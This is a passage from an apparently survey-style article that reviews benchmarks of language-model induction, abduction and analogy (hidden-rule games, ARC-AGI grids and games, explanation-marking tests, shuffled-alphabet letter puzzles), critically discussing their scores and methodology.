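This doesn't prove that negative testing caused the wins. The pattern also holds within individual models, so it isn't explained just by stronger models testing differently. GPT-5.2-Chat, for example, used positive tests 20% of the time in games it won and 50% in games it lost. But the difficulty of a game may have affected both how models tested and whether they won. Models won least often and ran the most positive tests when the target was "artifact", perhaps because they couldn't think of a good alternative to test. The statistical model doesn't adjust for the target category. Randomly assigning some players to seek counterexamples would be a better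 way to find out whether doing so helps.

The design of the games also favours negative tests, because the starting items nearly always suggest too narrow a category. The same strategy would fail in a game whose starting items suggested too broad a category.

Another weakness is that each model judged its own games. A separate copy of the model decided whether the proposed items fitted the rule and classified each test as positive or negative. Most judges agreed with a human annotator on 85 to 95% of the answers checked. The researchers found that judging errors had no clear effect on success, but the annotator checked at most one test and one guess per game. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of error on each judgement, about 65% of games with ten judgements would contain an error, but checking two judgements per game would find an error in only 19% of those games. Most of the games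 counted as error-free would then contain an error, which makes any effect of errors hard to detect.

When strong models lost, they had often considered hypotheses about spelling, such as "all items have exactly three vowels in their names". GPT-5.2-Chat did so at least once in 92% of the games it lost. This doesn't necessarily show a fixation on surface features, because the instructions said only that the items "share a common property", and spelling is a property. The model also had more chances to try spelling as a last resort in lost games, which ran to 20 turns, while its wins took fewer than six on average.

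### Hidden rules in chess, cards and dice

An earlier experiment found that reasoning models were worse at induction than ordinary ones. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Jin, Zhang and colleagues gave models records of games and asked them to state the rules. The models couldn't propose moves, so they could test a hypothesis only against the recorded ones.

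The games were chess, Texas Hold'em poker, dice and blackjack, each with both normal and invented rules. One invented chess piece moves any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In the dice game, a roll with a prime total beats everything else. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule meant the same as the true one.

The chess results below are averages over six normal and six invented rules. All these models are now outdated.

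| Model | Normal rules | Invented rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 41% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 99% | 17% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 99% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (reasoning) | 96% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 (reasoning) | 97% | 17% |

Some of the gap may come from the choice of models. The researchers ran the January version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3 has. GPT-4o may also have graded its own answers leniently. Human annotators checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with them all, but those verdicts were only on answers from o3.

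A piece may move only three times in a record, and several rules can fit three moves, but the scoring accepts only the intended rule. A model that thinks for longer may find an unusual rule that fits equally well and get no credit. Checking each stated rule against the recorded moves would separate these answers from real mistakes.

It is also unclear whether the length of the reasoning causes the harm. Asking GPT-4o to work step by step left its average on the invented chess rules at about 41%. But telling o3 to be concise and keep within 1,000 tokens raised its average from 17% to 30%. Example reasoning that avoided arithmetic raised it to 45%, and combining both with a template for breaking down the problem raised it to 50%. GPT-4o didn't receive the same help and might have improved with it too.

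### How errors enter and grow

Jin and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of reasoning, in which the solver repeatedly asks itself a smaller question, answers it and adjusts its belief. If eₖ is the distance between the belief and the truth after step k, then

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here αₖ measures how relevant the question is, from −1 for a thoroughly misleading one to 1 for a perfect one, γₖ is the size of the adjustment, and εₖ is random error in the answer. With γ = 0.5 and no random error, a perfect question halves the distance, an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one with α = −0.5 increases it by a quarter.

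Errors can thus come from a bad question, a bad answer or, the researchers add, stopping at the wrong time. They classified the errors of three reasoning models in each game and attributed 79 to 95% to bad answers, 3 to 14% to bad questions and 1 to 8% to the final summary. They list 1,109 errors for DeepSeek-R1 in chess, but its scores imply only about 820 wrong answers, so they presumably counted some answers more than once.

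The most common error, at 40 to 61% of the total, was using arithmetic that didn't suit the problem. In one example, a chess piece moves from b1 to i3, which is seven squares across and two up. The true rule is that the piece moves in a straight line and then shifts exactly two squares vertically. The model calculated the straight-line distance, √(7² + 2²) ≈ 7.28, and concluded that the piece could go anywhere within a distance of about 8. This error may come from training on mathematics problems, where calculating a distance often helps.

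Jin and colleagues also claim to prove that there is an ideal amount of reasoning, beyond which error rises again. Their own formula contradicts this. If α and γ stay constant, with αγ between 0 and 1, the expected squared error after N steps is

E(N) = L + (b₀ − L)ρ²ᴺ

where b₀ is the initial squared error, ρ = 1 − γα, and L is a constant that depends on the random error. Since ρ is between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks steadily and E(N) approaches L without turning back. For example, with b₀ = 1, L = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the error falls from 1 to 0.33, 0.16 and 0.11, and then levels off near 0.1. More steps hurt only if the first guess was already better than L, or if later steps are worse than earlier ones. The model therefore explains how misleading questions do damage, but not why long reasoning as such would.

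The newest models in Jin and colleagues' study date from spring 2025, and it is not known whether current models would give the same result. FalsifyBench, which tested mostly newer models, found an advantage for reasoning. But its models could also gather new evidence, unlike those in Jin and colleagues' study.

### From grids to games

The longest record of progress on induction comes from the ARC-AGI tests, which continue François Chollet's grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the original format but has harder rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. Together, people can therefore solve all the puzzles, but this result doesn't show that a typical person would.

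Models went from near-zero to near-perfect scores in about 18 months. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by the time ARC Prize, which runs the tests, published its 2025 competition results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

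ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Wason's experiment because the solver has to gather its own evidence. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the solver must find out what its actions do, work out the goal and then reach it.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch, March 2026 | under 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
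| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The launch figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the Claude Fable 5.2 figure comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Mowshowitz also quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra scores.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, compares the model with about 500 members of the public. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it wasn't winning just by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected that even models that could finish the games would need far more exploration than people.

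In another setup that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the board, a form of hypothesis testing that many FalsifyBench players neglected.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 setup changes

The two setups use the same games but differ in what the model retains. ARC Prize designed the standard setup to be the same for every developer. In it, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. For GPT-6 Astra, these tools keep the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

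The issue first arose with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* says the setup also cut off the oldest part of the history as a game went on, and that the two features together help explain why the model struggled to learn. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without special settings makes comparisons fair. It now reports scores both with and without special settings.

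Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, even with reasoning turned off. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum.

The standard score therefore combines two skills, inferring the rules and deciding what to write down. A person who forgot their conclusions after every move would also do badly, however good they were at induction. The adapted score is better evidence of whether a model can discover rules, but the standard score is fairer for comparing developers. As ARC Prize points out, neither score shows how well a model would do outside such games, which have fixed mechanics and definite goals.

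### Intended rules and shortcuts

In the ConceptARC experiment from the opening section, Beger and colleagues classified each rule a model stated as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them.

In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid on the test. o3's rule, to remove the smallest objects, didn't fit the examples.

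The published percentages can be used to calculate how often each class of rule led to the right grid. These figures are for puzzles given as text, with programming tools available.

| Model | Right grid after an intended rule | Right grid after an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

Intended and unintended rules both fitted every example, but the unintended ones failed on a new grid about half the time or more. Scoring models only on whether their grids are correct hides much of this problem. Of o3's rules, 21% were unintended when its grid was right and 52% when it was wrong.

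People relied on unintended rules much less often than the models did, but they saw the puzzles as coloured images, while the models read rows of numbers. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often. Some of this difference may come from the format. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they had to read the numbers.

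The digits in ARC puzzles are only labels for colours, so replacing them should make no difference. Beger and colleagues swapped each digit for a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and tested GPT-5.2 twice on each version. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that training on ARC puzzles had made the model too dependent on the usual digits. The model may also find symbols harder to read in a grid, which would lower its score even if it had never seen the puzzles. Testing how well it can copy grids of symbols would help separate the two explanations. The same swap would be a useful check on GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 95.8%.

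More examples per puzzle can rule out some shortcuts. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on their generated puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it drew 18% of the test grids correctly and got all ten grids right on 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it drew 77% of the grids correctly and got all ten right on 58% of puzzles, compared with 23% for Qwen3.5-27B with three examples. The extra examples also gave the small network more to train on, so this doesn't prove that shortcuts were the problem. Giving the language models 24 examples would be a more direct test.

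Some failures occur in drawing the answer rather than in finding the rule. On ConceptARC's counting puzzles, where the answer is usually a short row or column, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. On puzzles that involve cleaning up a pattern, where the solver must reproduce most of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. In Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles, the solver must show the count as coloured bars on top of the original grid, and Qwen3.5-27B got only 33% right.

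**New puzzles.** Models may also have trained on the public ARC puzzles, which makes unpublished ones valuable. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new puzzles for *PotARCin*, the five-part test of rule use from the opening section. The models passed all five parts on 1 to 8% of the new puzzles, compared with 21 to 58% of the public ones. Familiarity may explain part of this difference, but the new puzzles were also harder. The researchers place them between the original ARC puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. They kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it solved it.

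## Tests of choosing and producing explanations

The hidden-rule games and grid puzzles have an intended answer, but an observation can have several equally good explanations, which makes explanations harder to mark. Researchers test abduction through hypothesis selection, in which the model chooses from listed explanations, and hypothesis generation, in which it produces its own. Generation scores usually look worse, but they depend heavily on how strictly the explanations are marked. For one set of very short stories, GPT-5.4's explanations scored 94% under a lenient rule, while eight other models averaged 38% under a strict one.

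### One patient, two tasks

Suppose a tall, thin 20-year-old smoker suddenly feels a sharp pain on one side of the chest and becomes short of breath. In a selection test, the model gets this case with a list of possible diagnoses: pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), spontaneous pneumothorax (a lung that collapses without an injury), pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) and a panic attack. It can compare each one with the symptoms and choose pneumothorax, which typically affects tall, thin young people. Without the list, the model has to think of pneumothorax before it can compare it with the symptoms.

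The list also rules out everything that isn't on it, such as a pulled muscle, and it shows how specific the answer should be. A model that wrote only "pneumothorax" would be broadly correct, but a strict marker could reject the answer as broader than "spontaneous pneumothorax".

For their survey of abduction, Salimi and colleagues tested diagnosis with and without a list of possible answers, using DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated patient records. With the list, GPT-5.4 ranked the right diagnosis first for 79.75% of patients and in its top three for 98.7%. Without the list, its three diagnoses included the right one for 63% of patients.

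Some of that 36-point gap comes from the test format. If a list has six diagnoses, a random ranking puts the right one in the top three half the time, whereas random guessing without a list would almost never find it. The marking was also strict. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the diagnoses and accepted synonyms and abbreviations, but not broader, narrower or closely related diseases.

### Choosing from a list

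The survey's other selection tests range from two-sentence stories to long mysteries. In ART, the model is given two observations and chooses which of two events better connects them. For example, if Mia cycled to the shop and later walked home, "someone stole her bike" connects them better than "the shop was out of milk".

| Test | Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | People, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
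| ART | Choose the event that links two observations | 87.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE | Choose the likelier of two causes | 88.0% | 87.4% | 92.0% |
| DDXPlus | Rank the listed diagnoses (first choice) | 79.75% | 75.2% | not reported |
| True Detective | Solve a long mystery | 42.9% | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| MuSR | Identify the murderer in a short mystery | 60.8% | 68.0% | 92.1% |

The MuSR stories have two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%.

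It is unclear whether GPT-5.4 used extended reasoning. Salimi and colleagues report a temperature of zero and prompts that ask only for the answer, but they don't report a reasoning effort setting. The scores suggest that GPT-5.4 did little reasoning, if any, because GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, equalled it on ART and beat it on the murder mysteries, where working through the clues should help most. These results are therefore weak evidence about what reasoning models can do.

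Later models have done much better on long mysteries. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash but none of the strongest current ones, on 50 questions from each of 27 datasets. The best score on True Detective was 73.3%, well above the human average, although the best human solvers exceed 80%. The margin of error for 50 questions is about 12 points, too small to explain a 30-point rise. Memorization might explain part of the rise, because the mysteries have been public since 2023. On ART, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94%, slightly above the human average in the survey.

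Short selection tests may require very little explaining. *AbductionBench* also includes Jev, a commercial system with an unpublished architecture that returns a choice with probabilities and writes no text. Jev scored 86.7% on ART and 88% on e-CARE, close to the best language models, but only 36% on True Detective. A quick judgement of which option fits better is evidently enough for a two-sentence story, but not when the solver has to combine clues scattered across a long text.

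### Marking a written explanation

The survey's generation tests define success in very different ways.

| Test | What the model writes | What counts as success | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | An event that links two observations | Another model judges it a valid explanation | 94.0% |
| UNcommonsense | A reason for an unlikely outcome | Another model prefers it to one by a crowd worker | 84.0% |
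| DDXPlus | Three diagnoses | One of them is the recorded diagnosis | 63.0% |
| AbductionRules | One missing fact | It matches the expected fact | 99.6% |
| ProofWriter | Every fact that would fill the gap on its own | The whole set matches exactly | 21.5% |

AbductionRules and ProofWriter both test whether models can find missing facts in small systems of rules, so the 78-point difference between them needs explaining. Suppose anyone kind and rough is blue, anyone green is rough, and Anne is kind. Either "Anne is rough" or "Anne is green" would explain why Anne is blue, since being green would make her rough. (The trivial answer that Anne is blue doesn't count.) A model that gives only the first fact has found a good explanation, but ProofWriter's exact-match rule gives it no credit.

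A measure called F1 gives partial credit. If P is the share of the model's facts that are correct and R is the share of the correct facts that it found, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the example, P = 1 and R = ½, so F1 is ⅔. GPT-5.4's average F1 on ProofWriter was 61.6%, almost three times its exact-match score. The prompt asked for every fact, so the low exact-match score reflects a real failure to search completely. On AbductionRules, which asks for only one fact, GPT-5.4 usually finds an explanation. The ProofWriter questions may also be harder in other ways, since some need up to five steps.

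Nobody can list all the good explanations for an everyday event. A flat tyre, for example, would explain Mia's walk home as well as the theft of her bike does. In *AbductionBench*, though, a judge model compared each answer with a single reference explanation. Under this rule, the average score on ART fell from 84.5% when models chose an explanation to 38.2% when they wrote one. On e-CARE, it fell from 82.8% to 47.5%.

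The judge in the survey only had to decide whether the explanation was valid. Even the weakest model there, Qwen2.5 3B, produced valid explanations for 65% of the ART stories, compared with the 38% average under the stricter reference rule. The prompts and models differed, but a small, outdated model is unlikely to be better at explaining, so the reference rule must have rejected many good explanations. The validity rule may make the opposite error and accept vague ones. Both judges' verdicts are open to doubt, and *AbductionBench* reports that only samples of its judge's verdicts were checked.

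Automatic measures of similarity to a reference are even worse. UNcommonsense tests explanations of unlikely events, such as friends continuing to invite out someone who danced terribly and broke a friend's toe. A good explanation is that they found the dancing hilarious. Salimi and colleagues scored answers with BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. All eleven models in the survey scored between 87.9 and 89.9. GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest score, but the judge preferred its explanations to those of crowd workers 84% of the time, the highest rate of any model.

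Marking answers against a reference may also distort the measured effect of a chain of thought. In *AbductionBench*, asking for written reasoning raised the scores of seven of the eight models on NeuLR, where the task is to find one missing fact, but lowered the scores of seven on UNcommonsense. Finding a missing fact involves deduction, so writing out steps should help. On UNcommonsense, written reasoning may lead to worse explanations, or to equally good ones that are further from the reference. Having people compare the answers produced with and without it, while the reference is hidden, would show which.

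### One general rule or three particular ones

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested whether models prefer simple explanations when several fit. Sun and Saparov generated hierarchies of invented kinds, such as "dalpists" and "sarpers", in which every member of a lower kind also belongs to the kind above. A program hid some of the facts and listed observations that depended on them. The model had to supply the hidden facts, each of which could be a property of a kind, an individual's membership of a kind, or a link between two kinds.

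Here is a small example in the same style:

> Every rompus is a dalpist. Every sarper is a dalpist. Every gergit is a dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rainy.

Under what Sun and Saparov call weak accuracy, an explanation is correct if it accounts for every observation. Strong accuracy requires the hidden fact itself. In one example, the hidden fact is that all dalpists are rainy. Three other hypotheses, that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy, and Jerry is rainy, together account for every observation too, so they are correct under weak accuracy but not under strong accuracy.

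The researchers also calculate a quality score. Let n(h) be the number of times hypothesis h appears in the proofs of the observations. The quality of a set of hypotheses H, compared with the intended set H*, is

q(H) = (average of n(h) over H) / (average of n(h) over H*)

If H leaves any observation unexplained, its quality is 0. The general hypothesis appears in all three proofs, so its quality is 3/3 = 1. The particular hypotheses appear in one proof each, an average of 1, so their quality is 1/3. On 100 questions, the highest-scoring hypothesis matched the majority choice of three human annotators 79% of the time. Always choosing the shortest hypothesis would have matched it 51% of the time.

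When one fact was missing and the hierarchy had a single level, every model scored above 80%. The researchers then hid several facts at once and made the hierarchies taller. Going from one level to two lowered accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model in this experiment except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. If errors on each fact were independent, that rise would lower a score of 80% only to about 77%. Most of the drop must therefore come from the taller hierarchy, which gives the model more levels at which to place a hypothesis.

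The tallest hierarchies had four levels, with an average of 47 stated facts and 6.6 missing ones. Each model still explained all the observations in at least 20% of cases, but almost never found the intended set of hypotheses. The most common error at every height was adding unnecessary hypotheses, such as stating that a kind is rainy and repeating it for a kind below it.

Low weak accuracy is a more serious failure than it appears, because a model could score 100% by repeating the observations, each of which trivially accounts for itself. Models that failed must have left out observations or made logical errors, such as writing "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals".

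OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than Llama 3 70B on every measure. With short hierarchies, they explained all the observations almost every time, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and dropped faster as the hierarchies grew. Reasoning training thus made models much better at finding explanations that work, but they were still less reliable at finding the simplest one.

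Part of that gap may come from the instructions, since the paper's sample prompts ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations but don't ask for as few as possible. Preferring particular hypotheses isn't irrational, either. If all dalpists are rainy, then rompuses, sarpers and Jerry must be rainy too, so the general hypothesis can't be more probable than the three particular ones together. It also covers gergits, which nobody has observed.

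Sun and Saparov justify their score by assuming that theories with fewer basic facts are more probable from the start. This assumption suits their hierarchies, where a program hid one general fact. A scientist would usually prefer the general hypothesis too, because it explains why three different individuals share a property and makes predictions about new ones. But it is also defensible for a model to claim only what the observations support.

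### Counting exceptions

A program can also mark explanations without a reference answer. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave models rules that allow exceptions and asked them to explain apparent violations as exceptions. For example, a rule might say that anyone who supervises a trainee normally has a key, but in several offices some of these supervisors have none. The model must write one rule for all the offices that says who is an exception, such as "anyone who shares a desk". The real problems use abstract letters instead of people and keys, and each small world, like an office in this example, has 9 to 12 objects.

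The Z3 logic program checks whether the proposed rule accounts for every violation. A rule that made everyone an exception would pass this check, so Z3 also counts the exceptions and compares the total with the minimum that each world needs. A further check applies the rule to worlds that the model hasn't seen. Models with a thinking mode ran with it turned on and a budget of 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Rule works in the given worlds | Extra exceptions per world | Average length of rule, in symbols | Rule works in new worlds |
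|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 1.05 | 15 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 1.30 | 12 | 70% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96% | 1.55 | 11 | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 1.51 | 11 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 0.42 | 66 | 25% |

The minimum is a harsh standard because it allows a different set of exceptions in each world, while the model has to write one rule for all of them. Batzoglou also compared the models' rules with the rule the program used to build each problem. Claude Opus 4.6's rules needed about half an exception more per world, so at least half of their excess over the minimum was avoidable.

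GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum, but its rules were four to six times as long as those of the other models in the table, and only a quarter of them worked in new worlds. It seems to have combined conditions that happened to fit the cases it was shown. Some of the rules that models inferred from grid puzzles also depended on accidental features of the examples. The marking method doesn't explain the failures in new worlds, because any rule that worked there would have passed.

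### Real events and changing evidence

Explaining a real event involves sorting through scattered evidence, much of it irrelevant. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to use supporting documents to pick the most plausible direct cause of a real event from multiple options. Some wrong options were background factors that contributed only indirectly, and others were on a related subject but had no causal role. The competition attracted 122 participants and 518 submissions.

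*AbductionBench* includes this task, and models did fairly well on it. Gemma-4-31B did best, with an F1 of 88%, and GPT-5.6-Luna reached 84% with a chain of thought. F1 gives partial credit, so the models chose exactly the right set of causes less often than these scores suggest.

Models did much worse when evidence arrived in stages. In one test, they had to identify the hacking group behind a series of attacks using 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, given over four to six turns. The model named a group after each turn, and in 78.5% of the 400 runs it named the same one every time. The published figures imply that the first answer was wrong in 326 runs, and the model corrected it in only seven of them.

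This looks like attachment to the first hypothesis, but there are other possible reasons. A model that has never learned about a group can't name it, however much evidence it sees. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning for these runs, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which removes the stage where a reasoning model would normally reconsider. They could separate these explanations by first checking that the model can recognise the group from the complete evidence, then repeating the test with reasoning on.

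In another test, models had to question a simulated DDXPlus patient before choosing a diagnosis from a list. Their accuracy ranged from 18% to 44%, compared with GPT-5.4's 80% in the survey, where it received the whole case at once. Choosing useful questions is a separate skill, and models asked fewer relevant ones as the interviews went on. However, Gemma-4-E2B, one of the smallest models, got the best score, while Gemini-3.8-Flash got 22%. This ranking is so unusual that the test's set-up may be at fault. A keyword search supplied the patient's answers, and it could easily have returned the wrong answer to a sensibly worded question.

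### Harder to do or harder to mark

Comparisons between abduction and deduction usually score the two differently. The pooled medians in Salimi and colleagues' survey have this problem, as does the test on invented stories in which GPT-5.4 scored 26.5% at abduction. A fair comparison would use the same material and answer format for both.

In an older syllogism experiment by Abe and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 72% on deduction and 42% on abduction. Its abductive answers scored 52% when marked with the deductive key, which suggests that it was partly answering the deductive question instead. Eight worked examples raised its deductive score to 96% but lowered its abductive score to 29%. With the same number of examples, Llama 3 70B scored 85% on deduction and 75% on abduction, so much of its difficulty had apparently been in understanding what counted as an explanation. Running the same test on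 current reasoning models, with room for a chain of thought, would show how much of the remaining ten-point gap between deduction and abduction has closed.

Models seem to score low on short everyday explanations mostly because of how their answers are marked, since they do well when the judge accepts any valid answer. Marking can't explain GPT-5.4's failures in Batzoglou's new worlds or the avoidable exceptions in Claude Opus 4.6's rules.

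Those failures may not be specific to abduction, though. A deductive test usually accepts any valid proof, while the stricter abductive tests require the best explanation, which is like requiring the shortest proof. Davis and colleagues' mazes required the shortest path and involved no abduction, yet models often found a path that worked but was longer. Models may find abductive tests hard partly because they have to compare all the possible answers, not just find one that works.

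## Analogies with unfamiliar symbols and altered rules

Seven reasoning models averaged 87% on the analogy questions in the LogiEval exam set, their highest score for any type of reasoning. Scores have been much lower when researchers kept the relations in a puzzle but changed its symbols or layout. GPT-4's accuracy on number puzzles fell from 81% to 48% when the gap could be anywhere in the grid instead of at the end. The accuracy of two reasoning models from early 2025 fell from over 80% to 23% or less on large puzzles with distracting and uncertain values. Counting errors and very long prompts explain only part of these drops.

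### Letter strings and number grids

If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Other answers are defensible. For example, ijd follows from the rule "change the last letter to d". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies.

A language model has seen the alphabet countless times, so a correct answer may only show that it knows which letters usually follow each other. A shuffled alphabet separates the two possibilities. The relation "next in the order" still applies, but the familiar sequence now gives the wrong answer. Here is one such alphabet:

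> j r q a h v g m u o x y l k w b f z t n p d i c s e

Suppose b f z t becomes b f z n in an alphabet where n comes right after t and s comes right after c. The rule is again to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, so p d i c becomes p d i s. Wrong answers can show where a solver made a mistake.

| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
|---|---|
| p d i s | Takes the next letter in the shuffled alphabet |
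| p d i d | Takes the next letter in the ordinary alphabet |
| p d i n | Copies the new letter from the example |
| p d i e | Has the right rule but goes one place too far |

Matrix puzzles use a grid in which every row follows the same rules. In a simple one, the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a gap, which the solver should fill with 6. The puzzles are modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning that uses shapes.

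### GPT-3, GPT-4 and altered alphabets

The dispute over these puzzles began with GPT-3, and all the models involved are now outdated. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 beat the students' average on letter strings and on number matrices that the researchers invented for the study so that GPT-3 could not have seen them. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of letter-string problem. GPT-3 did clearly worse than the students only on stories, where the task was to pick the story with the same causal structure as another. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without any training on such problems.

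Damian Hodel and Jevin West challenged this in *Response* (2023), using a shuffled alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with symbols such as punctuation marks. The problems used six kinds of change, including adding the next letter, removing a repeated one and sorting a jumbled string. Some also had complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed string. More than 250 people attempted 14 problems each. The table gives average accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

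| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. The contrast was weaker on harder problems. People's accuracy also dropped substantially when a problem combined symbols with one complication, and both people and models did badly on problems with three complications. GPT-3's figure for one complication is inflated because it leaves out the symbol alphabets.

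The matrices gave a stranger result.

| Matrices | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Gap in a random position | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |

Swapping the digits for symbols barely changed the models' scores, so unfamiliar symbols don't always cause difficulty. Moving the gap lowered their scores by over 30 points, even though GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions. This is probably because these models are trained to continue a text. When the gap comes last, the answer is the natural continuation, but when it is in the first row, the model has to use rows that come after it. The prompt also asked for the answer alone, so GPT-4 couldn't first rewrite the grid in a more convenient order.

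The order of the answer choices, which should be irrelevant, also affected GPT-4's performance on story analogies. GPT-4 picked the right story 18 times out of 18 when that story came first and 13 times out of 18 (72%) when it came second. People scored 78% in either order.

### The counting explanation

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a model has to turn each letter into its position in the list to solve problems like the one above, and that language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it wrote programs to look up the positions without being prompted to, and its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's.

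There were fewer failures, but GPT-4 still got 20 of 60 problems wrong when the steps were one letter and 30 of 60 wrong when they were two letters, according to the errors listed in the reply. Its accuracy was therefore about 67% on the first set and 50% on the second.

| Kind of change | Correct, steps of one | Correct, steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
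| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Replace an out-of-place letter | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sort | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Many of the errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The change puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, but it also swaps the second and fourth letters. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues classified 23 of the 50 errors (46%) as valid alternatives, a rate similar to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell found among people's errors. Accepting those answers would raise GPT-4's scores to 83% and 72%.

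The experiment also changed two things at once. The researchers told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code typically wrote out its reasoning, so the improvement could have come from the chain of thought as well as from the counting. There is some evidence that code helped, because GPT-4 used it to measure the step in its only success at extending a sequence by steps of two, but not in the nine failures, where it wrongly took the step to be one. A version that reasoned in words but couldn't run code would have separated the two effects.

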